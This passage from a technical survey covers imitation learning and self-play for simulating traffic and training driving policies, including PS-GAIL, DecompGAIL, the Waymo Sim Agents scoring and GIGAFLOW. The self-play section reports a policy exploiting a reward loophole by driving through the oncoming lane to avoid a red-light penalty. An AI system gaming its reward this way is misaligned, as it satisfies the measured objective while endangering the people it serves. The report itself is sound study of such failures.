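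A learner should reproduce people's driving mistakes if it will simulate traffic for testing automated vehicles, but not if it will drive an actual car. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that distracted drivers exist, so poor driving software should have some collisions in a realistic simulation.

Simulators can also control the other cars without learning, but the results are crude. If the cars replay their recorded paths, they don't give way to a vehicle that has left its recorded path, which makes human drivers look more aggressive than they are. Cars that follow simple rules tend to give way too readily. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) reports that such rules capture important features of traffic as a whole but reproduce differences between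 individual drivers poorly.

### One policy for a hundred cars

Researchers first applied GAIL to traffic by training a policy to drive one car among cars that replayed recordings. This worked until copies of the policy drove every car. Each copy then had neighbours that behaved unlike the recorded ones, one car's small errors disturbed the cars nearby, and the drift that GAIL was meant to fix returned.

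*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2018) trained the cars together instead. In its method, parameter-sharing GAIL (PS-GAIL), one neural network drives every car, using what that car can observe, and one critic scores how human each car's driving looks. Training starts with few learned cars and adds ten at a time, ending with 100. The recordings cover 45 minutes on each of two Californian motorways. Cars trained this way collided and left the road less often than those trained with single-agent GAIL.

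PS-GAIL assumes that all drivers have the same reward function, and that a driver's reward doesn't depend on what others do at that moment. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true. Some drivers value a smooth ride more than others do, and some will change lanes only if nobody else is doing so.

PS-GAIL's cars still crashed, left the road and braked hard too often. Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, added penalties for these events in a method called reward augmented imitation learning (RAIL). It solves

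$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}[D(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[D(s,a)]+r\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{1}_U(s,a)]$$

where the critic $D$ gives high scores to human driving, $U$ is the set of unwanted events and $r$ is the penalty. In the simplest version, a collision or leaving the road costs the full penalty, and braking harder than 3 m/s² costs half. RAIL's cars collided and left the road less often than PS-GAIL's, and their lane changes and spacing were closer to those of people.

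According to the paper's theory, even perfect training would not reproduce human traffic exactly. The penalty removes unwanted events even when human drivers cause them, so it suits driving a car better than simulating traffic. Sharing one policy also averages across drivers. Suppose half the drivers keep a one-second gap to the car in front and half keep a three-second gap. A shared policy without memory can produce both gaps as often as they occur in the recordings, but a single simulated car may switch between them, which no real driver did.

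Burn-InfoGAIL (Kuefler and Kochenderfer, 2017) gives the policy a hidden style code to prevent such switching. Training encourages the policy to drive in ways that reveal the code. Before a simulation starts, the method infers a car's code from a short stretch of its recorded driving (the "burn-in"), and the simulated car continues in that style. The idea is the same as inferring a team member's plan, except that driving style lasts for the whole journey.

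### Penalising one car for another's crash

PS-GAIL becomes less stable as each car takes more neighbours into account. *DecompGAIL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how the discriminator assigns rewards. In its example, a red car is driving well when a green car nearby hits a yellow one. The red car's reward depends on everything around it. Real recordings hardly ever contain such a crash, so the discriminator classifies the scene as fake and gives the red car a low reward despite its good driving.

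The number of such distractions grows quickly, since five neighbours form 10 pairs that could behave unrealistically and 20 form 190. This is the problem of finding which teammate was at fault, except that there can be many more teammates, and most have little to do with the car in question.

DecompGAIL withholds the irrelevant information. One classifier sees only the car's path and the map, and estimates the probability $S_i$ that a real driver produced that path. Another sees the paths of the car and a single neighbour $j$, and gives a similar estimate $I_{ij}$. The car's reward is

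$$r_i=-\log(1-S_i)-\sum_j w_{ij}\log(1-I_{ij}),\qquad w_{ij}=\alpha e^{-d_{ij}/\beta}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two cars. No classifier looks at the green and yellow cars together when it judges the red one, so their crash no longer lowers $r_i$. At the best setting, $\beta=2.5$, a neighbour at a distance of 5 counts about 3,000 times as much as one at 25.

Guo and colleagues then add a share of the neighbours' rewards to each car's own, so that a car doesn't improve its realism by making its neighbours drive oddly. This brings back some of the original problem, because the green car's crash lowers its own reward and therefore slightly lowers the red car's. The share is smaller for more distant neighbours. Guo and colleagues found that a nearly uniform share added noise and made the simulation a little less realistic.

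In the comparison of PS-GAIL and DecompGAIL, only the discriminator differed. As PS-GAIL went from using 5 neighbours to 10 and then to all those within 60 metres, its discriminator's scores became lower and more erratic. DecompGAIL used all the neighbours within 60 metres, and its average score stayed near 0.5, the value at which a discriminator cannot distinguish real driving from simulated driving.

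### How the Waymo challenge scores a simulator

The usual test for such methods is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali and colleagues at the automated-driving company Waymo introduced in 2023. Its data come from 103,354 recorded 20-second segments, or about 574 hours. Waymo cut these into overlapping nine-second scenes, with 486,995 for training, 44,097 for validation and 44,920 for testing. Entrants get a map and the first second of a test scene and must produce 32 different simulations of the next eight seconds. A scene contains up to 128 road users, including pedestrians and cyclists.

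Only one real future exists for each scene, so the challenge measures how probable that future is according to the simulator. For a feature such as speed, the scorer pools the values from a road user's 32 simulated futures into a histogram $\hat p$. If $x_t$ is the recorded value at time $t$, the score for the feature is

$$m=\exp\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\hat p(x_t)\Big)$$

If the real car held a steady 10 m/s and a quarter of the simulated values fall in the same bin, $m$ is 0.25.

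The overall score is a weighted average over several features. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, Shi and Shen, 2025) lists the 2025 weights. Collisions and leaving the road count for 25% each. Four measures of speed and acceleration make up 20%, and the remaining 30% covers distances to other objects and to the road edge, time to collision and running red lights. For collisions, the scorer checks only whether one happened at any point. If the real car didn't crash but 2 of its 32 simulated versions did, the car's collision score is about 30/32, or 0.94.

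Even the recorded traffic doesn't score 1, because the histograms ignore timing. A car that accelerates evenly through eight speed bins spends an eighth of its time in each, so its speed score is 0.125 even if every simulated future exactly copies the real one. The practical maximum is the recordings' own score, which *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives as 0.8330 on the 2025 metric.

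The table compares this ceiling with some published test results. SMART is a behavior-cloned model that predicts each road user's next small movement from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model predicts the next word. DecompGAIL and SMART-R1 (Pei et al.) both start from SMART, and SMART-R1 adds reinforcement fine-tuning on the challenge's score.

| | Overall | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
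| Constant speed and direction | 0.3985 | 0.2253 | 0.4327 | 0.4535 |
| SMART | 0.7814 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.4919 | 0.8152 | 0.9176 |
| Recorded traffic | 0.8330 | 0.5565 | 0.8576 | 0.9593 |

DecompGAIL closes about a tenth of the gap between cloning and recorded traffic. With the category weights applied, interaction between road users accounts for about 40% of the remaining gap. On a sample of 880 validation scenes, fine-tuning with both of DecompGAIL's classifiers raised the cloned model's score from 0.7836 to 0.7889, but fine-tuning with only one lowered it, to 0.7772 with the map classifier and 0.7801 with the neighbour classifier.

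Scores from the first challenge may not be directly comparable with later ones. The best entry scored 0.517 and the recordings scored 0.765, but Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* notes that the calculation of collisions and road departures changed in December 2023. Waymo's *Challenges* states that there is no formal challenge in 2026, although the leaderboards remain open.

### Likeness is not safety

The score rewards a simulator for colliding where the recorded car collided. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested how a driver who never errs would score by copying everyone's path exactly in 5,000 recorded scenes, then deleting every collision and departure from the road. The result scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

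A simulator of human traffic arguably should lose points for making no mistakes, but many of the mistakes in the recorded data never happened. In Cornelisse's sample, 4.2% of paths contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, and Cornelisse considers the collisions almost certainly to be labelling errors. A model that reproduces them is copying sensor and labelling errors rather than drivers' mistakes.

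The simulators also make mistakes that aren't in the recordings. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, counted failures among all moving road users. (Their collision rate for the recordings is well below Cornelisse's, which covers a selected group of road users.) They tested CAT-K, a refined version of SMART that scored 0.7846 on the leaderboard, with and without their own correction, CRAFT:

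| | Recorded traffic | CAT-K | CAT-K with CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road users that collide | 0.56% | 3.41% | 2.46% |
| Road users that leave the road | 1.59% | 2.54% | 2.26% |
| Scenes with a traffic violation | 20.7% | 36.5% | 26.6% |
| Waymo score in this test | – | 0.7647 | 0.7189 |

So in a simulator that scored within 0.002 of the best leaderboard score in the previous table, road users collided six times as often as in the recordings. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) similarly reports that the imitator in its comparison had the highest Waymo score, 0.755, despite a worse collision rate.

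Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to causes that the recording vehicle's sensors missed. If a car ahead brakes for an obstacle hidden behind a lorry, the recording contains the braking but not the obstacle, and the model learns to make cars stop sometimes for no apparent reason. The same problem arose in the earlier village example, where the flood was out of the camera's view.

CRAFT runs the simulator many times from the same recorded start and uses rules to mark collisions, violations and implausible movements. It uses these examples to train an evaluator that gives each candidate movement a score $R$. The simulator then multiplies the movement's original probability by $e^{\beta R}$. The simulator produced fewer failures after this change, but that doesn't show that hidden causes led to the failures, since the evaluator discourages collisions whatever their cause.

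The Waymo score fell as the driving became safer. Wang and colleagues argue that the score favours closeness to incomplete recordings, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse simulation. Their figures suggest that it also fell because the simulated futures became less varied. Without CRAFT, the average simulated path was 3.9 metres from the recorded one and the best of the 32 was 2.0 metres away. With CRAFT, these distances were 3.5 and 3.3 metres, so the 32 futures had become nearly alike. Real drivers in the same situation do different things, so a simulator that has lost this variety is less realistic in a way that matters for testing.

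### Rare events and unfamiliar vehicles

The futures in the Waymo test set total about 100 hours, even counting the overlaps. Montali and colleagues say that the data contain few of the unusual events in real driving, and suggest adding more close calls and collisions. Failing to reproduce such events would hardly lower a simulator's score anyway. If one road user in 10,000 does something that the simulator can never produce, the average falls by at most about 0.0001.

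Some entrants to the first challenge reduced collisions by generating many futures and discarding those with collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that this can also discard crashes that the automated vehicle caused. Driving software tested in such a simulator would look safer than it is.

A safety test also depends on how people react to software that drives unlike anyone in the data. Waymo's *Sim Agents* challenge requires each entry to generate the automated vehicle separately from the other road users, so that new software could in principle replace it. But the challenge doesn't make that replacement. Entrants upload finished simulations in which the automated vehicle is their own imitation of the recorded one. Montali and colleagues left tests with unseen driving software to future work.

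This is the coverage problem from the theory of equilibrium data, with the new software as the player who deviates. Suppose the software merges into gaps that no recorded driver would have tried. The recordings don't show whether the driver behind would brake, swerve, or honk and keep going. A simulator can make reckless software look safe by having that driver always brake, or make reasonable software look dangerous by having them never brake. Two simulators could differ in this way and still have the same Waymo score.

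### Style is easier to measure than skill

The Waymo recordings do show differences between drivers. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* measures four of them for each road user: distance from danger, keeping to the road, low speed and gentle acceleration. It subtracts what is normal for the surroundings from each measurement, because otherwise every driver on an empty motorway would count as careful. The paper's model, CNeVA, learns to generate movement from these adjusted measurements, so a user can ask for a slower driver in the same scene, for example.

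The requests for speed and acceleration had strong effects, and the request for more safety had a weaker one. An early version met the request for low speed by stalling 76% of the cars. The final version kept 95% of the recorded speed. Asking cars to stay on the road improved the training measure but did not reduce how often they left the road. CNeVA's overall Waymo score was 0.7145, well below the leaders. The paper attributes this mainly to collisions and departures from the road as errors build up over the eight seconds.

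None of these measurements shows how skilled a driver is. Someone who keeps far from other cars could be an expert or just nervous. Methods that estimate expertise by comparing demonstrators need plenty of data from each one, but a Waymo scene follows a driver for only nine seconds, and nothing links that driver to any other scene. A good driver may also look like everyone else until something goes wrong, which rarely happens in nine seconds.

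### More data of the right kind

Recording more ordinary traffic adds few rare situations. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept a fixed set of 100,000 real scenes and added up to 237,000 simulated scenes of situations that people seldom get into. Its learners drive a car from camera images, so the aim is to drive well rather than to reproduce human errors.

A simulated scene is made by moving the recorded car off its path, by up to 20 metres along the road and 2 metres sideways, and rendering what its cameras would have seen. The learner then needs an example of what to do next. This comes either from the human manoeuvre in the data that best leads back to the recorded path, or from a rule-based planner that has full knowledge of the scene but drives less like a person.

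All three kinds of learner improved steadily as the simulated data grew, by up to 8.6 points on a benchmark of difficult scenes and 2.9 points on a broader one. The planner's more exploratory examples were more useful, so demonstrations don't have to come from humans to help a model learn to drive. This fits the theory, because the gain came from seeing new states with a competent action in each.

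Some of the improvement on difficult scenes may come from familiarity, because that benchmark includes 4,164 synthetic scenes made with the same rendering technique as the training data. Tian and colleagues also used parts of the benchmark's scoring formula to decide which simulated examples to keep. That formula multiplies the rest of the score by penalties for collisions the car causes and for leaving the drivable area, so either failure greatly lowers the learner's score. In the Waymo challenge, by contrast, a perfect score would require the learner to crash wherever the recorded driver did.

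## What do reinforcement learning and self-play add to imitation in driving?

Besides learning from recorded or simulated examples, a learner can practise and receive rewards or penalties for what happens, as RAIL's cars did on simulated motorways. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined imitation of over 100,000 miles of human city driving with reinforcement learning on simple rewards, and grouped its test scenes by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone could do well in the easy scenes, which the recordings covered well. In the hardest scenes, adding the rewards cut failures by over 38%. This is consistent with poor coverage of those scenes, since a penalty for crashing applies even in situations that no recording contains.

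More recordings might have helped too. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* trained imitators based on SMART, the cloned traffic model described earlier, on growing amounts of Waymo data. Each then drove one car through 10,000 new scenes in which everyone else replayed their recorded movements:

| Human driving used | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 30 hours | 52 days |
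|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions the imitator caused | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.9% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The last halving took about 42 times as much data. If that trend continued, the next would take about six years of recorded driving. When copies of the imitator drove all the cars, collisions fell only from 11.9% to 6.1% over the whole range of dataset sizes. More data therefore improves the imitator only slowly, and it can't remove mistakes that the recorded drivers make.

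### Fine-tuning in closed loop

SMART first learns in open loop, predicting each movement from a recorded past. In simulation, it runs in closed loop, continuing from its own earlier movements, so it can drift. Closed-loop fine-tuning corrects the model while it runs this way.

CAT-K does this with supervised learning. At each step it takes the few movements to which the model assigns the highest probability, carries out the one closest to the recorded path, and trains the model to stay near that path from wherever it ends up.

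SMART-R1, the model by Pei and colleagues, adds reinforcement learning between two rounds of CAT-K. The model simulates a scene, and the Waymo challenge's own scoring procedure gives the result a realism score $r$. Subtracting 0.77, roughly the model's average score before this stage, gives $A=r-0.77$. In effect, each update then increases

$$A\,\log\pi(\text{simulated movements})-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{before}})$$

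so movements from simulations that scored above 0.77 become more likely and the others less likely. The second term keeps the model close to what it had learned before.

By the test scores given earlier, reinforcement learning accounts for only about a quarter of SMART-R1's improvement over SMART, and CAT-K accounts for the rest. The benefit also depends on the fine-tuning algorithm. In a smaller test, three standard ones (PPO, DPO and GRPO) all lowered the model's score, from 0.7734 to between 0.7611 and 0.7701.

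Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, also use the realism score as the reward, but they work out how much each simulation contributes to it. The score belongs to a whole set of simulations of the same scene, so they recalculate it with each one left out in turn. If $R_{-i}$ is the score without simulation $i$, that simulation's reward is

$$r_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_{-j}-R_{-i}$$

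Suppose there are four simulations, and leaving out each one in turn gives scores of 0.76, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.80. The average is 0.78, so the first simulation gets a reward of 0.02, because the set is worse without it, and the last gets −0.02. The reward is highest for a simulation that matches the recording in a way the others don't. The update then makes simulations with high rewards more likely, again with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

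One pass through the training data raised the test score from 0.7824 to 0.7867, against 0.7856 for CAT-K. On the full validation set the gain was smaller, from 0.7804 to 0.7830, with a standard error of about 0.0003. That error also puts some of Pei and colleagues' smaller comparisons in doubt. They used about 880 scenes, for which the standard error would be around 0.002, larger than the 0.0006 that their reinforcement-learning stage added there. (Comparing models on the same scenes removes some of this noise.)

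On a fifth of the validation scenes, RLFTSim's realism reward lowered the collision rate from 5.67% to 4.53%. A reward that penalised only collisions and leaving the road gave almost the same rate, 4.51%, but it lowered the realism score to 0.7786 on the full validation set. The realism reward could reduce collisions this much because most of them were simulator errors that the recorded drivers had not made.

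However, this reward does not correct the drivers' own mistakes, because repeating them raises the score. Fine-tuning on realism brings the learner back towards the recorded behaviour, so it is a better form of imitation. To drive better than people, a car needs a reward that isn't based on matching them.

### Rewards that disagree with the recording

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, argue that relying too much on flawed recordings can perpetuate unsafe behaviour. Their reward for a movement is

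$$r=\pm\,e^{-\alpha d}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the recorded path, and the sign is negative if the movement causes a collision. A simulated driver who copies a recorded crash exactly therefore gets the worst possible reward. But a crash far from the recorded path costs almost nothing, because the exponential is then close to zero. Fine-tuning with this reward raised SMART's realism score by 0.0084, but raised CAT-K's by only 0.0001.

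In *RIFT*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) let the user choose the reward. A model trained by imitation generates several paths for a car, and fine-tuning changes only the part that scores them. The same human-like manoeuvres remain available, but the model selects among them differently. Chen and colleagues also drop the penalty for moving away from the imitated behaviour, because users may want something quite different. They acknowledge that rewards matching human preferences are hard to design, and that earlier methods that retrained the whole model on such rewards often made it less realistic.

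### Learning to drive without demonstrations

In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the cars and learn from the rewards they collect. Unlike recorded traffic, the other cars react to the learner and improve along with it.

Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, used maps, starting positions and destinations from the Waymo data but no human actions. Each car earned a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. The policy has only about 50,000 parameters and trained for 24 hours on one GPU. The paper reports one billion steps of experience in one passage and two billion in another.

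In 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of the self-play cars reached their destinations, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Cornelisse and colleagues contrast this with two leading imitation models, whose road users collided in 5–6% of scenes. But the self-play cars had an easier task, since they knew where the recorded driver had ended up, disappeared on arrival, and met only copies of themselves. The last difference matters most, because copies can avoid crashes by following a convention that no human driver knows.

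GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used far more experience. Its policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation, or about 9,500 years, in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. A single network of six million parameters controlled cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The designers randomised the weight each road user gave to collisions, red lights, comfort and other factors. Each road user had access to its own weights but not those of others, so it had to learn to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive against the traffic. The range of driving styles therefore comes from this randomisation and is not inferred from data.

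Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. Two of these use recorded human traffic:

| | Scenes | Collisions | The designers' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,118 | 15 | 9 unavoidable (bad starting positions or sensor noise), 4 with pedestrians who did not react, 2 after others ran red lights |
| Waymax | 44,097 | 187 | 5 avoidable and at least partly the policy's fault |

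These collision rates are low, but they are weaker evidence about driving among people than they seem. The scenes start from human recordings, but in both benchmarks a rule-based model then controls the other vehicles. In Waymax, those vehicles follow the recorded human paths but not the recorded speeds.

When GIGAFLOW's policy drove every vehicle and all of them put safety first, the policy covered over 3 million kilometres between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The simulated drivers had the advantage of sharing conventions with everyone they met, so these figures don't show that the policy would be safer than a person on a real road. The policy scored 0.62 for realism in the Waymo challenge, which is surprisingly high for one trained without human driving data.

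### What the rewards leave out

Self-play needs no demonstrations, but whoever writes the reward must still supply some knowledge of human driving. A car rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. GIGAFLOW's reward therefore also covers keeping to the lane, facing the right way, obeying lights and stop signs, and not accelerating or braking too sharply.

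Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, show how much can go wrong at this stage. They trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy them. On three benchmarks in the CARLA simulator, their better policy scored between 23 and 30 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW scored between 92 and 99. This is not a strict replication, because their networks were about a tenth of the size and were trained on 57 or 630 simulated years instead of 9,500, without CARLA's maps.

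One failure came from a loophole in the reward. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalized the car for crossing it. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the rest happened because CARLA applies a stricter rule when a light changes.

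Sisask and colleagues trained cars through self-play without a penalty for running stop signs, because their map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. The cars still learned to give way when another vehicle was coming, but usually drove straight through otherwise. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations, there was nobody the car had to give way to. In another 24%, the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place, and in 14% it created a dangerous situation.

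The cars learned to give way because failing to do so causes collisions, which the reward penalises. They didn't learn to stop at an empty junction because stopping there didn't help them avoid collisions. An imitator could have learned to stop there from recordings, without anyone having to think of rewarding it, but it would also have picked up the habits of drivers who roll through stop signs.

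### Keeping self-play close to people

A compromise is to reward safe driving and penalise distance from a cloned human policy. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) tried this in driving, but a slow simulator limited it to 200 scenes and 140 million steps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* used 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. With $\tau$ for the clone, $\pi$ for the policy in training and $o$ for what a car observes, it minimises

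$$\mathcal L_{\text{self-play}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{o\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big]$$

The average covers all the situations the policy gets into, including ones missing from the human driving data, so the clone serves as a rough guide in those too.

Suppose a cloned Ben waits on the narrow road 90% of the time. A policy that makes him go 99% of the time has a divergence of 3.8, compared with 0.14 for one that makes him wait 99% of the time. If both conventions get the two cars through equally well, self-play alone does not favour either, so even a small $\lambda$ is enough to favour the human one. This may explain why the method needs so little data, although the paper says the mechanism is not well understood.

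The clone learned only from the path of the car that made each recording, which is usually the best in the scene. The results below are for new scenes:

| | Human driving used | Caused a collision among replayed people | Left the road among replayed people | Collided when copies drove every car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
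| Self-play with a clone | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with a clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Self-play with a clone | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, the policy caused a third as many collisions as plain self-play and fewer than half as many as an imitator trained on 2,500 times the data. Its collisions were also less severe, with 2% above 15 mph, against 23% for plain self-play. It took 6.4 seconds on average to reach its destination instead of 3.8, kept longer gaps and cut in less. Its realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725, and more human data did not raise it further. Only its off-road rate got worse, at about twice that of plain self-play.

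This is good evidence that a little human data helps a policy trained by self-play fit in better with recorded human driving. It is weaker evidence about how people and the policy would adjust to each other, because replayed drivers cannot respond. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the rate of collisions caused by the policy rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

Researchers disagree about how closely driving policies should follow human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) keeps self-play close to a large imitation model, because policies that only maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation losses tie a policy to the recorded behaviour instead of letting it explore alternatives.

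Both are partly right. The penalty above grows whenever the policy assigns too little probability to something the clone often does, whether that is a useful convention or a bad habit. Rewards can outweigh this penalty, and the trained policies did drive much better than their clones. But the reward covered only arriving, colliding and leaving the road. If human drivers follow too closely but seldom crash because of it, the reward does little to correct the habit. A designer who wants the conventions without the errors still has to choose careful demonstrators or specify which habits are errors.

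### No results from real roads yet

All the collision rates above come from simulation, and there is no measured evidence from public roads that self-play makes a car safer, with or without human data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say nobody should make claims about the physical world until such policies have been transferred to it. Driving in Tartu is still a goal for Sisask and colleagues. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents self-play as a way to train autonomous trucks for rare and dangerous combinations of events, but the company's description of its training is not evidence of fewer crashes.

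Even moving from one simulator to another can be hard. Sisask and colleagues' cars made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training randomly varied the strength of their steering and acceleration by up to 10%. Real cars also have to use their sensors to work out where other road users are, whereas most self-play policies receive the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has begun to address this by training on simulated camera images. It replaces reinforcement learning with a method based on DAgger, in which a teacher supplies the right action in whatever situations the learner reaches.

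## Does multi-agent imitation scale to large populations?

Some traffic simulators control up to 128 road users at once, so having many agents is not an obstacle in itself. The difficulty is the number of ways their actions can combine. If 20 agents have 5 actions each, every state has $5^{20}$ joint actions, or about $9.5\times10^{13}$. Evaluating them all for one state would take about three years at a million per second, and no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of them.

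One way to avoid this is to divide the problem between the agents. Each agent estimates the value of only its own actions, which takes 100 numbers per state for the whole team instead of 95 trillion, and often all the agents share one neural network. The other way is to track only the share of the population in each situation, rather than individual agents. This works for populations of any size, but it assumes that the agents are interchangeable, which is false when demonstrators differ in skill.

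### Dividing the value between agents

IQ-Learn, the single-agent method that served as a baseline in several earlier experiments, computes the value of a state from the values $Q$ of all the actions available there:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

For a team, this sum runs over every joint action. Bui, Mai and Nguyen, in *Inverse Factorized Soft Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (2024), give each agent its own short sum instead and then combine the results:

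$$V_i(o_i)=\log\sum_{a_i}e^{Q_i(o_i,a_i)},\qquad V_{\text{team}}=M(V_1,\dots,V_n)$$

Here $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $M$ is a small mixing network whose weights depend on the state of the whole game. The weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Bui and colleagues prove that for a given mixing network of this kind, the training objective has a single best solution in the agents' values. Their method, MIFQ, also needs no discriminator, which makes training more stable than in multi-agent GAIL.

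They tested it on StarCraft battles, using 4,096 recordings of well-trained programs for each task. The table shows the percentage of battles won, averaged over the game's three factions.

| | 5 v 5 | 10 v 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 80.6 | 82.8 |
| MIFQ | 68.5 | 69.8 |
| IQ-Learn with the agents' values added up | 35.1 | 30.5 |
| Multi-agent GAIL | 24.1 | 20.2 |
| Separate IQ-Learn | 24.0 | 15.7 |
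| Behaviour cloning | 16.1 | 7.0 |

Doubling the size of the team did not reduce MIFQ's wins, but it cut those of behavioral cloning by more than half. MIFQ's advantage depends on the task, though. Cloning beat it in two of three simpler games with two or three agents.

Bui and colleagues acknowledge that MIFQ performs poorly on the largest StarCraft maps and needs many clean demonstrations. MisoDICE, which also combines separate values for each agent, lost most of its battles in the tests described earlier, which used large maps and few clean demonstrations.

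MIFQ still produces a product policy, so factoring the values makes training cheaper but doesn't help the agents to agree on a convention.

Jeon and colleagues (2020) proposed a more efficient version of MA-AIRL that uses an attention mechanism. With it, the part of the network that evaluates an agent can give more weight to the teammates that matter most to that agent. In practice, the efficiency gain grew with the number of agents.

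### Many agents or many demonstrators?

A dataset can have many demonstrators but few agents. For *Mixed-Initiative Multiagent Apprenticeship Learning for Human Training of Robot Teams* (2023), Seraj, Xiong and colleagues recruited 55 people, each of whom controlled a whole team of simulated firefighting robots. Some robots could find fires but not put them out, and the others could put them out but not see them, so they had to communicate.

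In MixTURE, a person demonstrates only what the robots should do, and the robots work out their own messages during training. The same people also gave demonstrations in which they chose the messages, and multi-agent GAIL learned from those. When people left the messages to the robots, they reported 44% less workload and played better. MixTURE learned the task from the human data, but multi-agent GAIL did not. This may be partly because multi-agent GAIL had worse demonstrations.

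The 55 people varied in strategy and ability, but each recording contains one person's plan for the whole team, so it never shows someone misunderstanding a teammate or compensating for a weaker one. Seraj and colleagues say that MixTURE doesn't yet account for suboptimal demonstrations.

With demonstrations from a near-optimal search program, teams of 3, 6 and 10 robots trained with MixTURE put out the fires in 22, 35 and 56 steps on average, while teams trained with multi-agent GAIL took between 77 and 80. However, the map also grew from 25 squares to 400, so each robot in the largest team had nearly five times as much ground to cover as each robot in the smallest. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of adding robots.

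*Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (Chandra, Karnan and colleagues, 2024) infers a separate reward for each person in a crowd, since one may care most about avoiding collisions and another about arriving quickly. The algorithm adjusts one person's reward, recomputes the paths, and moves on to the next person, repeating until the simulated paths resemble the recorded ones.

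The method treats people's choices as noisy, and it infers the amount of noise from how sharply a person's costs rise when they leave their path. People mostly walk in straight lines at a steady speed. Under the simple model of movement that Chandra and colleagues use, the costs then have almost no curvature, so the calculation fails. Chandra and colleagues adjust the numbers to make it work, but the adjustment treats people as less random than they are.

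On recordings from a busy campus junction, the method ranked first among leading methods and did more than twice as well as its single-agent version. In sparser crowds it ranked third. These rankings measure how well it predicts individual paths, which is easier than simulating a crowd that keeps behaving realistically. The method also needs more computation as the crowd grows, because each person adds a separate reward to fit and another player to the game.

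The table brings these tests together.

| Method | Agents at once | Demonstrators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent GAIL (2018) | 2 in the speaker-and-listener game, 10 in later StarCraft tests | Trained programs | Matched the demonstrators with 2 agents, won 1–31% of battles with 10 |
| Jeon and colleagues (2020) | Small and larger simulated teams | Trained programs | Less practice than MA-AIRL, especially in larger teams |
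| MixTURE (2023) | 3, 6 and 10 | A near-optimal program | Fires out in 22–56 steps, against 77–80 for multi-agent GAIL |
| MixTURE, human data (2023) | A small robot team | 55 people, one per team | Learned the task where multi-agent GAIL failed |
| MIFQ (2024) | 2 to 10 | Trained programs | Won 59–77% of StarCraft battles, against 74–90% for the demonstrators |
| Chandra and colleagues (2024) | People crossing a campus junction | The same people, of unknown skill | First in path prediction in a dense crowd, third in sparser ones |

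Only the last row involves real people of differing ability acting together. The traffic simulators described earlier belong in the same category and have the most agents, but using one network for all drivers blurs the differences between them.

### Replacing the others by their distribution

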